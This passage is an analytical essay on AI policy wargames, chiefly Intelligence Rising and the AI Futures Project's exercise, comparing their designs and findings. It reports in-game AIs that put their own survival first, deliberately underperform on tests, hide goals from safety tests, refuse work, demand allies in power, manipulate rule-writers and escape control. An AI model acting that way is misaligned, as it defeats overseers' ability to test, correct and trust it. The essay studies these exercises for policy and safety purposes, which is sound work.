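The facilitator decides outcomes using both judgment and dice. In the slides, a 5 or 6 on a six-sided die is a success, and in the version that Avin and colleagues describe, a research project gets one die for each unit of talent. If one success is enough, the chance of succeeding with *n* dice is 1 − (2/3)ⁿ, or about 56% with two dice and 80% with four. Policy actions are harder to resolve because no set of rules can anticipate them all. Facilitators have differed over what happens when a state nationalises a company and how safe an advanced system is.

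### One turn, step by step

This turn is invented, but most of its moves come from examples in Gruetzemacher and colleagues. The turn takes about half an hour and represents two years.

The facilitator first describes the world. Language models are selling well, propaganda made with them is spreading, and global stability has fallen from its starting value of 7 out of 10 to 5. The teams then negotiate. China's players go straight to Tencent's table. The US players ask Alphabet to work on autonomous weapons, and Alphabet wants lighter regulation in return. Each team then commits to its moves:

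| Team | Public action | Secret action | Main research project |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | More visas for AI researchers | Lighter regulation for Alphabet in exchange for weapons research | AI safety |
| China | Investment in chip factories | A cyber operation to copy Alphabet's research | Automated discovery of software weaknesses |
| Alphabet | New research centres in Europe and Africa | An attempt to hire Tencent's best researchers | The next level of language technology |
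| Tencent | University scholarships | Help with China's cyber operation | New consumer products |

The facilitator rolls four dice for Alphabet's project. One comes up 5, which opens the next level. This brings new products but also threatens office jobs, and stability will suffer unless somebody uses an action to address the job losses. China's operation also succeeds, and the facilitator privately tells the Chinese players that they have Alphabet's research, without informing Alphabet. Every second turn, there is an election, and the facilitator also rolls to see whether the American president's party keeps power.

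Alphabet's players now believe they are ahead of China when the two are level. Next turn, they might turn down an agreement that they would have accepted had they known about the theft. Everyone hears the same briefing in RAND's format, so this kind of mistake can't arise there.

### What three facilitators remember

Existing groups arranged 38 of the 43 runs. They included think tanks and nonprofits, university courses, students and two insurance companies. The other five took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement long interested in AI risk. AI companies arranged only four of the 43, and the list has no category for governments, although three runs come under "other". Players made decisions for AI companies in every run, but they usually did not work for one.

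Players tended to know the subject. In at least ten runs, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and at least 39 runs included some people with expert knowledge. Their knowledge makes technically absurd moves less likely, but it doesn't show how a chief executive would behave.

The findings come from the memories of Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher, who each facilitated between 15 and 20 runs. They had filled in a form describing the main events after only 17 of the 43 runs. For the study, each reread his own forms and listed his observations separately. Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any of the runs, then led a session in which they grouped the observations into 12 clusters.

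Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge this method's weaknesses. The facilitators helped design the game, decided what happened in it, supplied the evidence and wrote the paper. They also regularly exchanged lessons, so their recollections are not independent. They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and their players were mostly young, educated, affluent people from Europe and North America. The paper usually reports that something happened "often" or "in a few games", without giving a count. It is reasonable evidence that certain things can happen when informed people play, but weak evidence of how often they happen.

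### Races and broken agreements

When research is public, the companies almost always race each other. They recruit each other's researchers and put most of their capacity into whatever will speed up further research. Companies spend a lot of time telling both governments how important safety is, but many ignore it themselves until the end or try to get governments to pay for it. States often join the race through subsidies, procurement or partnerships with their own companies. States compete directly in what the paper calls a large minority of games, usually after nationalisation.

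Races become most dangerous when one side is about to win, and in quite a few runs the runner-up attacked. In one example, China and Tencent learn that Alphabet is pursuing transformative AI and launch a joint cyber operation to stop the project or steal it. The losing side may feel justified, because a rival with transformative AI could threaten its independence. The facilitators say that running the game has made them much more worried about a war over AI. They have also come to accept the idea of China winning, particularly if a treaty protected the autonomy of Western states.

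Several teams often reach transformative AI in the final turn, and each rolls separately for safety. One unsafe system is enough for the game to end badly. If each of three teams had an 80% chance of a safe system and the rolls were independent, all three would be safe only 51% of the time. A close race therefore adds risk even if every team is fairly careful.

Agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly are rare, and most of them break. The facilitator may secretly ask each party whether it will comply or defect, and defection is harder if the players have worked on verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity defects. In another of the paper's examples, Microsoft signs a treaty against advancing capabilities before the safety research is complete, then secretly keeps advancing them. Negotiations that begin in the last turn are rushed and usually fail to satisfy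 both states.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues associate good outcomes with early trust-building, strong verification and a pause before any team reaches the highest level. In almost every run, at least one team advocates for safety, but that alone is not enough. Teams that stop apparently do so before they have something to deploy. No team that had transformative AI ever delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost all runs.

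### Companies and their governments

Teams tend to divide into national blocs. Players for China and Tencent or Baidu often spend most of a run at the same table without being told to. American companies usually side with the US government too, but they deceive it far more often than Chinese companies deceive theirs, and they expect something in return for help. For example, they may resist developing autonomous weapons, then agree to do it secretly in exchange for resources.

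Nationalisation is also easier for China. When a US team tries it, the facilitator may require extra rolls to represent opposition in Congress or a lawsuit by the company. The more common result is a public-private partnership, in which the company often keeps the final decision about deployment while the government provides military protection. The officials in Two Moonshots, who offered a company money and data, could have ended up in a similar position.

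These patterns rest on how mostly Western players imagined China, and partly on the facilitators' rulings. The extra rolls for American nationalisation are realistic enough, but they account for part of the difference between the two countries.

### Cyberattacks and sudden crises

Theft of model weights (an AI model's trained parameters) or research secrets was one of the most common events across all the runs. Teams that had invested heavily in AI often found near the end that a rival had stolen their work because they had neglected security. Surprisingly often, one bloc led in AI while the other led in cyber power, so a single successful theft could reverse their positions in the race. Companies and governments sometimes pooled their defences, but these could still fail on an unlucky dice roll.

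Cyber power also seemed more destabilising than military power. The facilitators suggest that states build up their armies in public but their hacking capacity in private, and that players saw a cyberattack as less of a violation than a military attack. A government in this game can therefore do serious damage before its rivals know it has that capacity.

Physical crises are usually set in Taiwan, because its factories make the most advanced chips. In around a third of the most recent runs, China invaded the island and seized the factories, which set American companies back considerably but did not stop AI development. Elections also cause trouble. US teams sometimes use both their actions on domestic politics, and a new president may abandon earlier agreements. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say changes from a Democratic to a Republican president tend to end badly, though players portrayed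 Republican presidents in very different ways. Because so few players are likely to come from Republican circles, this is among the findings I would trust least as a forecast.

### A game in Paris

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a 2025 run in Paris with 12 players, who were former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Gruetzemacher moderated. An hour in, when the game had reached 2026, the US team blocked all chip exports to China to hold back its AI. Gruetzemacher told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

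The teams kept making breakthroughs, which put human-level systems within reach by 2027. In that turn none of them spent anything on safety research. Gruetzemacher warned that if they avoided a war, an AI catastrophe was now a matter of time, but that cooperation might still save them. The players distrusted one another and carried on. Sometime in 2027, one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, found weaknesses that let it escape human control, and eventually killed everyone with new nanotechnology.

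The players chose the export ban, neglected safety and deployed the model. The moderator judged how the ban affected the risk of invasion. Nobody at the table chose the extinction by nanotechnology, which came from the narration and rules. The players' refusal to change course after an explicit warning is more informative than these outcomes, although they knew that the warning concerned a fictional world and that the game would soon end.

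Gruetzemacher told TIME that he hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". The run probably achieved this, but players might have learned more about keeping an agreement in place from a run that ended better.

### What swapping seats does

An official who plays a company, or an AI researcher who plays a state, has to pursue goals they may oppose in their real job. For example, when a regulator plays Alphabet's chief executive, Tencent may be putting a unit of talent into capabilities for every unit she puts into safety, and she can easily hide a project from Washington. After two turns, she may be doing things she would investigate at work. She could return to her agency with a better idea of which questions companies would prefer not to answer.

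A researcher who plays the US president knows which safety measures he wants, but he has two actions, an election is coming, and he may not know what the companies are researching in secret. He may be surprised that waiting for a problem to appear before regulating it seems less foolish than it did when he was working as a researcher.

There is some evidence that people forecast decisions in conflicts better when they act out the roles involved than when they only imagine them. Avin and colleagues cite work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who found that both experts and novices forecast these decisions very poorly when told to imagine themselves in another person's position. Groups that took on the roles and interacted predicted the decisions much more accurately.

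Roles also bias the people who take them. In experiments that Avin and colleagues describe, people with the same data made different forecasts depending on their assigned role, and role-players interpreted the same briefing differently. This bias helps an official who plays an executive feel how an honest executive might come to believe that a model is safe enough, but the official's new opinion of the company may be partly a product of the role.

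Observers learn less about the organisation being played when players swap roles. In early structured games, most players had some idea of what a US president wants and can do, but not all knew this about the head of an AI laboratory. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that Western players felt more comfortable in Western roles, but saw no clear sign that confidence made a portrayal accurate. Even US citizens had difficulty switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. Players with technical backgrounds concentrated on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance or markets.

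This casts some doubt on the finding that governments respond slowly and without much imagination. Players on government teams often struggled to invent effective regulation, and some were still working on misinformation while companies pursued transformative AI. Real governments may well behave like that, but an AI researcher who has never drafted a regulation would also struggle. The paper's remedy, early advice from outside experts, would help in either case. Playing the same scenario twice, with players switching roles, would help distinguish the two explanations. If serving officials found better policies than researchers did in the same role, some of the slowness in earlier games would be due to the players.

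The facilitators believe that swapping roles builds empathy and challenges simple stories about who should lead AI development. They base this on conversations with players during and just after a run, which can't show whether the effect lasts.

### Does a race game simply produce races?

The obvious objection to Intelligence Rising is that players race because its makers designed the game around a race. TIME notes that the makers' view that AGI will arrive soon and is very likely to be dangerous is "baked into the game's rules". If that view is wrong, the game's stories will have little to do with reality.

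Much of this is correct, and the makers concede a good deal of it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, and they call it implicitly zero-sum. They also made technology advance faster than they expected it to in reality, partly because the politics of 2050 would be too unfamiliar to play. Avin and colleagues say they point out this bias in every debriefing. A race in such a game is therefore not evidence that one will happen in the real world.

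The rules do not explain all the patterns equally well, however:

| Pattern | How far the rules encourage it |
|---|---|
| Companies outpace regulators | Strongly: the designers intended this unless governments act early |
| Global stability falls | Strongly: new technologies bring concerns that reduce it |
| The runner-up attacks | Partly: a team about to lose has few other ways to stop the winner |
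| Agreements break | Partly: the facilitator may invite each party to defect |
| Nobody delays deployment | Less: the facilitator usually offered delay as an option |
| Chinese teams take safety seriously | Very little: this came mainly from how players saw the role |

The refusal to delay is the most interesting of these, because the facilitator's question should have encouraged caution and many of the players already knew about AI risk. But the rules gave them a reason to gamble, since deploying offered a chance of winning and waiting risked losing to a rival. After four hours, players may also simply want to see the result of the dice roll.

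The end of the session also distorts behaviour. A team that breaks a treaty in the closing minutes faces no later turn in which the other teams can punish it, whereas a real state would have to deal with the other parties for years. This probably explains some of the last-minute defections and attacks, and running the game without telling players when it will end could show how many.

The makers can fairly reply that a race between companies and states was a plausible assumption. From 2022, Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, held classified planning sessions in the White House Situation Room on the possible arrival of AGI. He told TIME that officials tried to anticipate American and Chinese moves, including by "playing them against each other". Gruetzemacher and colleagues say the game's fast timetable also proved surprisingly more accurate than they had intended.

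This makes the game more relevant, but it doesn't turn its patterns into predictions. They are best read as examples of what might go wrong if companies and states are already racing. Stolen research, an attack by the losing side and an unverified treaty are all plausible, and planners can prepare for each without believing in this particular technology tree. To learn whether a race would start, the makers would have to vary the rules, for example by rewarding teams jointly for a stable outcome, slowing the technology down, or letting a company earn as much from a safe, modest product as from AGI.

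### Changes to the game since 2023

In 2023 the makers added a "policy tree", which reflects newer research on how to govern advanced AI. The 43 runs behind the published patterns exclude any that used it, so they describe an older game in which governments had to invent most of their policies unaided. Comparing the two versions would be a good test of the claim that governments are slow. If players given a set of policies acted earlier, a shortage of ideas would explain part of the delay. The makers also created a separate mechanism for computing power after a participant asked for one.

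Their choice of companies has held up less well than their timetable. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the game focused on giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft while smaller companies were producing many of the best systems. They also acknowledge that it dealt poorly with the rise of open models. By March 2025 a team could play OpenAI or the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Gruetzemacher told Axios that players in online games tend to lose interest or answer emails, and that attempts to make the game much shorter had failed. He also wanted to play it with members of the Trump administration. RAND's two-hour format might suit them better.

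The claim that playing changes people's beliefs still rests mainly on the facilitators' impressions. CSER says organisers survey participants before and after the exercise, and the 2025 paper announced a separate study using surveys and interviews, but it is unclear whether that study has come out.

A charity called Technology Strategy Roleplay now runs Intelligence Rising, and it has brought in more than 250 participants from governments, technology companies, think tanks and elsewhere, according to a Google DeepMind text republished by The Living Library. The game also interested DeepMind in helping to design one of its own, about how AI may affect science and society. The programme for SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026) listed a session on 2 June at which DeepMind, the charity and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency would present Science 2030, a role-playing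 game about the next five years of AI in science. A developer that helps design a game can correct mistakes about how laboratories work. It can also build its own view of AI into the rules, so players of Science 2030 have as much reason to ask about the designers' assumptions as players of Intelligence Rising do.

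## The AI Futures Project's exercise, in which one player is the AI

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, one of the players acts as the AI, whereas in the Paris run of Intelligence Rising, the AI that wiped out humanity appeared only in the moderator's narration. A dice roll determines the AI's goals, and the other players have to work with it without knowing whether it is on their side.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that makes forecasts about AI, is best known for AI 2027, a scenario it published in 2025. In that scenario, AI systems become better than the best human researchers at building new AI systems, and superhuman AI follows by the end of 2027. It has two endings, one of them disastrous for humanity, and choices by groups such as the US and Chinese governments determine which one happens. The project's executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on scenario planning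 at OpenAI.

The AI 2027 scenario drew on more than a dozen exercises with hundreds of people. Players now start from a situation in the scenario and see AI improve at the speed forecast there. Because the exercise and the scenario have shaped each other, a later run that resembles AI 2027 is weak support for the forecast.

### The situation at the start

The standard version begins in April 2027. An American company has just built a "superhuman coder", an AI that programs better than any person. China has stolen the model's weights and runs its own copy, and AI is speeding up research on both sides.

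The project chose this moment because it is the last one in the scenario that its researchers see as anything like a robust prediction. They think major government intervention is unlikely before a company has automated research engineering, and that no AI company will soon have security good enough to stop China. After April 2027, they expect major governments to consider extreme moves.

This starting point brings players to the hardest decisions quickly, but it also takes away some of their best options. They can't protect the model from theft, and a government that wants talks with China has to begin them during a close race. An official who leaves convinced that it was already too late will think so partly because of when the organisers chose to start the game.

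Other groups have changed the starting date. The *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance opens in January 2028. By then, a leading US company has an AI that works like a remote employee. It matches the company's best engineers at coding and human experts at a growing range of other tasks.

### Seats and turns

The exercise needs eight to 14 people. In the Montréal version, they play the US government, China, the press and public, the AIs, and a leading AI company, which has separate roles for its leadership and its safety team. Each turn lasts about 30 minutes and covers one to three fictional months. The project says the exercise takes four hours, enough for at most eight turns, or eight to 24 fictional months. One participant remembers a run that took more than six hours.

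Splitting the company into two roles is a clear advantage over RAND's scenarios, in which the company had a single position, presented in a briefing. The safety team's player can warn the leadership, be overruled, and then decide whether to take the warning to the President. This exercise could show whether such a warning reaches the President and what the company's leadership does to stop it.

In this exercise, the AI becomes more capable every round unless someone slows it down, whereas teams in Intelligence Rising have to commit research capacity and roll dice for each advance.

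### Playing the AI

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played the AI in a run with about a dozen people. The people playing the President and his chief of staff sat opposite him, and the man on his left represented everyone who works on AI safety. A member of the AI 2027 team facilitated.

Adler first rolled dice to determine the AI's values. The resulting AI was not evil, but it would put its own survival above what was right for humanity if the two conflicted.

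For much of a game, an AI with this goal could behave exactly like a loyal one, answering questions truthfully and helping with research while the company keeps it running. The conflict begins when the company wants to retrain it, shut it down or replace it. Replacement would come up early in a scenario about AI that builds better AI, and Adler's character was improving at that work. The player then has to decide whether to build the successor as instructed, give it the same goal of surviving, or do the job badly on purpose.

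The other players can test the AI, but they may learn very little from a test. Suppose, using invented figures, that half the possible dice results produce an AI that shares its developer's aims and half produce a misaligned one, whose goals conflict with those aims. An aligned AI passes a certain safety test 99% of the time, and a misaligned AI that is trying to hide its goals passes 95% of the time. A pass then lowers the probability that the AI is misaligned only from 50% to 49%.

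Players can also mistake an aligned AI for a misaligned one. According to one story that has circulated among players, the Western AI was on humanity's side, but whenever the Western governments tried to test its abilities, it announced that it was deliberately underperforming. They were horrified and assumed that it was misaligned. After the game, the AI's player explained that the aim had been a smooth transition to a world with AGI.

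The dice make the exercise less realistic in one respect, because everyone knows from them that the AI may be hostile. A real company might trust its own tests and never seriously consider the possibility. The organisers also set the odds, and they believe, as Adler does, that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want. The number of runs with a misaligned AI is therefore no evidence of how likely a real AI is to be misaligned.

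Adler points out another weakness: he is not a superintelligence, and his plans were probably all worse than those a real one would devise. In the later rounds, the facilitator has to guess, either letting the AI fail where a cleverer one would have succeeded or letting a mediocre plan work because the character is supposed to be brilliant.

In a June 2025 account in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, Adler wrote that the simulation had changed how he thinks about AI risk. He already believed that AI might turn out misaligned, but he valued the role for showing him what it is like to try to succeed as a misaligned AI. This seems a good reason to give the role to developers' staff. People who write safety tests could learn a lot from spending an afternoon trying to get past them.

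### AIs that refuse to work

The AI's player can also do things that no one would think to script. In one run, all the AIs were misaligned, and they more or less refused to build superintelligence because they doubted they could control it. In another, the Trump administration had taken over the leading American company. The company's AI stopped improving AI capabilities and demanded that people it trusted be put in power, but it was still willing to sabotage China's progress.

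A misaligned AI has a reason to refuse to build superintelligence, because it might be unable to control its successor, just as people might be unable to control it. But it is also under some of the same pressure to go ahead, since it may expect another company's AI to do so if it refuses. And if an AI slightly smarter than people could work out how to control the next model, it would have little reason to refuse. An exercise can draw attention to this possibility but can't show how likely it is, because no player knows how hard the control problem is for a machine.

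### How the runs end

The AI Futures Project has summarized its runs in a single paragraph, without giving counts for the outcomes. Most runs end with the development of superintelligence. In some, governments fail to act and the leading company ends up with the power. The AI follows human intentions in some runs but not in others. Cyberattacks occur in every run, China invades Taiwan in some, and a few escalate to a third world war.

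Intelligence Rising has produced many of the same events, partly because both exercises have the United States and China racing to build the same technology. The overlap is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if the set-ups differed.

In September 2025, an animal-welfare organisation in Warsaw ran an adapted version of the exercise for 19 leaders of its movement. In this version, set in 2029, China exports an AI-run system for raising chickens. The players spent four rounds on farming, food prices and protests. By the last round, the United States and China were close to a world war, as they had been in an earlier run of the animal version. The organisers said they should have forced more of the moves to be about animals. The structure inherited from the original exercise probably contributed a good deal to the drift towards war, since it happened even in a game about chickens.

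### A worried Washington and a worried Beijing

In two variants, the organisers assumed that one of the two governments was competent and very worried about AI. A participant who played both reported opposite results:

| | A worried US government | A worried Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| What it wanted | An international pause for as long as possible | To avoid both human extinction and American dominance in AI |
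| Its bargaining position | It was ahead and could offer China a share of the future | It was behind in computing power and had little to offer |
| What happened | The pause succeeded | The pause did not happen |
| Who won | The humans, easily | The AIs, easily |

The participant explains this in terms of leverage. Without a deal, the United States can carry on and probably win the race, accepting some risk that AI takes over. China therefore gains from almost any agreement that gives it a share of the benefits. A worried China cannot make the same threat, because it could put everything into catching up and might still fail to move a US government and a leading company that don't mind the risk. China's players could not even persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support their proposal, because those countries were afraid to oppose Washington.

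Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively and wanted to try the variant again. China also had little time, since the game started about nine months before superintelligence. At one to three months a turn, it had between three and nine turns to negotiate a treaty with an unwilling opponent.

The AI in the China variant wanted power but accepted some ethical limits. The American companies mostly tested for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway, so they missed the problem. It then gained influence through persuasion. Once AIs were capable enough, every important person needed an AI adviser, and the AIs exploited disagreements among the humans. They could also influence the people who wrote the rules for AI behaviour, so an AI that obeyed its rules could become dangerous by getting them changed.

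The player used OpenAI's published specification for its models as a guide. The AI put principles such as human rights first and its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, second. When a power struggle broke out inside an American lab, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write that prompt. Developers can use this finding by deciding in advance who may change the instructions and who has to approve the change. The finding is also more useful than the result of the game, because it doesn't depend on an AI being as persuasive as the organisers supposed. The participant doubted that real AIs would be that persuasive.

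### What two runs can show

The two runs may have differed in much more than which government was worried, so they don't show that the world is safe if Washington worries and lost if only Beijing does. The players, the facilitator's rulings and the AI's goals could all have affected the result. If half the possible dice results give an aligned AI, two runs will have one aligned and one misaligned AI half the time, whatever the governments do.

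A cheaper wargame, played by language models, also showed how much a small change can matter. In the game, described in War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, models played Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. They avoided war, even after the researchers gave Red tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. The researchers suspect that the objective caused the change, but they say they ran each version too few times to rule out other explanations. The AI Futures Project's variants also gave a government a new objective, and only one run with it and one without it are known.

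A few more runs would help show whether the variant affects who wins. Suppose the organisers fixed the AI's goals, assigned players at random and ran each variant five times. If the humans won all five runs of the US variant and lost all five of the other, chance would be a poor explanation, because only one of the 252 ways to distribute five wins among ten runs puts them all in the US variant. With 12 players and four hours per run, the ten runs would take 480 hours of people's time, which is a lot for volunteers but modest for a government deciding whether to seek a treaty.

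Until then, the reasoning about leverage is more useful than the score, because a reader can examine it without trusting the game. The country with more computing power would plausibly find a pause easier to negotiate. But the exercise doesn't show that a US government would want a pause, because the organisers assumed it would.

The same assumption underlies the project's policy proposal. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", recommends that the US and Chinese governments intervene to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In July 2026, Semafor's *View* compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics, personal interest and greed. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the project had aimed for careful analysis rather than persuasion. The exercise can't show whether leaders would act this way, because its American players were told to be competent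 and worried. A better test would be to give officials ordinary instructions and see what evidence, if any, persuaded them to propose a pause.

A reader of *AI 2040* raised a different objection, that the plan leaves out a government takeover of the AI companies even though one might be popular. The exercise has already explored this possibility, since the run with the rebellious American AI included such a takeover.

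### Who has played

The project says it has run the exercise more than 30 times. Each run has eight to 14 players, so at least 240 places have been filled, though some people have played more than once. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The project does not mention serving officials from the executive branch, who would make most of the government's decisions in a crisis like the one in the exercise.

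Developers' staff have therefore taken part, but it is not clear that they were the players who made the company's decisions. An Anthropic researcher may have played China, and Adler, who had worked at OpenAI, played the AI. The participant in the two variants kept all the players' roles private under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what was said but not who said it. This confidentiality probably makes employees more candid, but it also means outsiders can't tell whether a company's choices in the game came from someone who had worked at an AI company.

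Even a researcher playing their own employer's chief executive would have to guess how the board and investors would react. Researchers are probably better suited to playing the safety team, where they could show what they would report and how long they would wait before going over their managers' heads.

There appears to be no public record of the individual runs. When someone asked online for a collection of stories from them, other players replied with more stories. These are entertaining and sometimes useful, but people are more likely to remember a run in which the AI mutinied than one in which the players argued about export controls for four hours.

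### The game master's quick rulings

The Montréal organisers call the facilitator "Reality". The facilitator plays everyone not assigned to a player, rules on contested actions and rolls dice when they judge a result uncertain enough to need it.

A 30-minute turn leaves the facilitator little time for rulings. If 12 players each try one contested move and the facilitator has ten minutes for the results, each ruling gets 50 seconds. In that time, the facilitator may have to decide whether missiles can destroy a data centre, whether Brazil will defy the United States, or whether an AI can talk a president out of a treaty. One participant complained that players' creative strategies got whatever quick ruling the game master had time for, rather than an accurate response.

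Having a player act as the AI makes this problem worse. A diplomat can judge whether an offer to Brazil is believable, but nobody has experience of persuasion by a superintelligence. If the facilitator thinks such persuasion would be irresistible, the AI will tend to win, but the same moves will lead to a different outcome if the facilitator thinks presidents ignore most advice.

In the China variant, the rulings also had to cover how many different AIs there were. One reader objected that the real world would contain thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals, far more than the handful that seemed to matter in the game. An organiser replied that the game did include many, but the five largest groups controlled about 90% of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. Copies of one company's AI made up 20% of the total at first and more than half at one point. Focusing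 on a few groups is a reasonable simplification if computing power stays so concentrated, but that concentration was part of the game's model.

Organisers could set the most important odds beforehand, use a second referee and keep a list of rulings that players can challenge in the debriefing. Different facilitators could also rule on the same recorded moves. If they disagreed about who won, readers would know to give the ending little weight.

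Language models may eventually take over some of the work of running these exercises. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in a CIA journal, describes a prototype that uses them to play in wargames. A model could draft the reactions of twenty minor countries while the facilitator concentrated on the main dispute. But it would have its own biases, and it would be a questionable referee in a game about how far to trust an AI.

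### The case for a shorter game

The participant who complained about quick rulings had also played a similar game that lasted an hour and a half. They thought they might have learned about as much from it as from the AI Futures Project's game, which lasted more than six hours. This is one person's impression, but it is plausible, because players can grasp within a turn or two that a powerful AI may be hiding its goals. Later turns add detail, but also more rulings about technology that nobody understands.

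RAND's *Infinite Potential* games fit into two hours, but their script doesn't allow for a player with secret aims. An AI with hidden goals needs several turns to earn trust and then abuse it, or to raise suspicions that turn out to be unfounded. A 90-minute game with 30-minute turns would have three turns and no time for a debriefing.

In six hours, organisers could run a 90-minute version four times, changing only the AI's goals and keeping them secret until the end. Players would see how often they trusted an AI they shouldn't have or turned against a friendly one. They would get better with practice, so the fourth game would not be a fair comparison with the first, but that improvement might be the main reason for developers' safety staff to attend.

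## How the designs differ and what each choice does

The best-documented exercises compare as follows:

| | CISA, 2024 | RAND's US scenarios | European cabinet exercises | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | CISA, at Microsoft and Scale AI | RAND | RAND Europe, AISI and Mila | Its designers, now a charity | The project's staff or local groups |
| Length | Four hours (first exercise) | Two hours | Not stated in RAND's summary | Four to five hours | About four hours |
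| Players | More than 50 in the first, about 150 over both | 10 to 16 | 15 to 20 | Usually 8 to 12 | 8 to 14 |
| Developers' place | Players, as themselves | Characters in the briefing | Character in the briefing | Two of four teams, usually played by outsiders | Company roles, but who fills them is private |
| Turns | Three modules | Two | Two | Several, about half an hour each | Up to eight |
| Adjudication | Apparently none | None, fixed script | Apparently none, second turn written in advance | Facilitator and dice | Facilitator, with dice for uncertain results |
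| Confidentiality | Companies named, their answers not | Players unnamed | Players unnamed, sessions pooled | Types of group published | Chatham House Rule in at least two runs |
| Published product | Scenario document and playbook | After-action reports | Report with six priorities | Facilitators' paper on 43 runs | One-paragraph summary |

The exercises differ in too many ways for the table to show what any single design choice did, but it does show a pattern in who took part. RAND's exercises drew senior officials, but the developer was a character in the scenario. Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project's exercise gave companies their own seats, but apparently attracted few serving officials. Only CISA had officials and developers play themselves, and its scenario was an intrusion, the kind of incident they were least likely to disagree about.

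### Who is invited, and at what rank

Wargames produce what War on the Rocks calls "human data", because players bring their institutions' knowledge and their own tolerance for risk to the game. The choice of players may therefore affect the findings as much as the scenario does.

Senior participants can say what their organisation would decide and can change its plans right after the exercise. But they are hard to schedule, and a chief executive is unlikely to think aloud in front of a regulator. More junior staff know the procedures and may be the ones on call at night, but they can only guess what their bosses would approve.

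The developers' representatives and the officials should at least have similar authority. Suppose a deputy secretary asks a developer's policy manager whether the company would switch off its agents, and he says he would have to check. The officials may go home thinking that developers are evasive, when the organisers had invited the wrong person. Organisers can reduce this risk by listing the decisions that the scenario requires and inviting someone who could make each of them.

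The exercises also differ in how they recruited players. For Robot Insurgency, RAND followed up recommendations and chose to mix technical experts with other policymakers. Groups for Intelligence Rising came by word of mouth, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that these groups skewed towards people interested in AI strategy and risk. Both methods find willing players but can easily miss busy sceptics who would sit on a real committee.

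Exercises can bring together people from different sectors. Partnership on AI's *Planning for more than one future* describes a workshop on AI and work in which roughly a third of the participants came from industry, including frontier labs, and most of the others came from unions and civil society organisations. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, which draws partly on games, concludes that the AI community should manage the technical and operational risks of developing and deploying AI. If so, exercises about those risks need to include some of the people who would manage them.

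### Their own role or someone else's

In two of the four Robot Insurgency groups, current or former senior officials played committee roles in which they had direct experience. Having people play their own jobs is the best way to test a procedure. A company's lawyer, for example, can say what she would need to see before approving a call to the government, and she also gets to know the person she would call.

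A developer's employee has reasons to be careful about what she says in an exercise. The officials taking part may regulate her company, and her answers about an invented incident could affect how they treat a real one. But if the developer's players only repeat the company's published policy, the organisers probably learn only what the company already tells the public.

Swapping roles, as Intelligence Rising's players usually do, removes some of this pressure but makes the portrayals less reliable. An official may play a chief executive as someone who cares only about beating competitors. If company employees in the room laugh at the portrayal, it is probably inaccurate.

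Organisers could combine own-role play with role-swapping by having everyone play their own role for most of the exercise and swap for one decision near the end. Swapping first would be worse, because people who have just played a ruthless executive may have trouble returning to their normal judgment.

### Shared or private information

When everyone hears the same briefing, a group can start discussing its decisions almost at once, and the organisers can compare its answers with those of other groups. A shared briefing suits an exercise about what the government needs, but not one about the government's relations with a developer.

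When all players get the same briefing, an exercise can make trust look too easy. If the officials know that the company's test results are complete, they have no reason to wonder what it left out, and the company has nothing to hide. Quick agreement on how much to trust the developer would be a warning sign that the briefing had this effect.

Private information allows concealment but requires more work. When Intelligence Rising moved online, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found it harder to follow the overall story through parallel video chats and private messages. They also found that players were more creative in person.

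An exercise with secrets should end with the teams revealing them. Otherwise officials may leave believing that the company lied, when it had never received the information they wanted. If the secrets are too elaborate, players start trying to solve the organisers' puzzle and stop thinking about what their organisation would do.

### A fixed story or one that players can change

*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes "quantitative" games from "qualitative" ones. In quantitative games, players choose from a list of options, and rules determine the consequences. In qualitative games, players can describe any realistic action, and a moderator decides the result if the game depends on it. RAND combines open discussion with a fixed script.

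A fixed story costs little to run and needs no referee, but the players' choices don't change it. This weakness becomes obvious when a developer takes part. If the company tells the government everything in turn 1 and the briefing for turn 2 assumes that it kept quiet, the players will see that their choice didn't matter, and they may put less effort into the next one.

If players can change the story, a refusal or an early warning can have consequences, but somebody has to decide what they are. A referee from government may assume that a company can shut down its agents in minutes, while one from a developer may assume that officials always leak information. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe using a "white cell", one or more people who only adjudicate, when players might doubt the facilitator's objectivity. In an exercise with both officials and developers, the white cell could consist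 of one former official and one former developer employee. If players spend more time arguing with the referees than with each other, the story probably gives them more freedom than the rules can handle.

As a compromise that takes less work, organisers can also identify the one decision that matters most, such as whether the company reports an incident, and write two versions of the following turn.

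### How near the scenario lies

RAND's format sets the crisis a year or so ahead, so players can use existing laws and agencies and familiar technology. A turn in Intelligence Rising can cover two years, which leaves room for larger changes in technology and politics but requires players to imagine institutions that don't exist.

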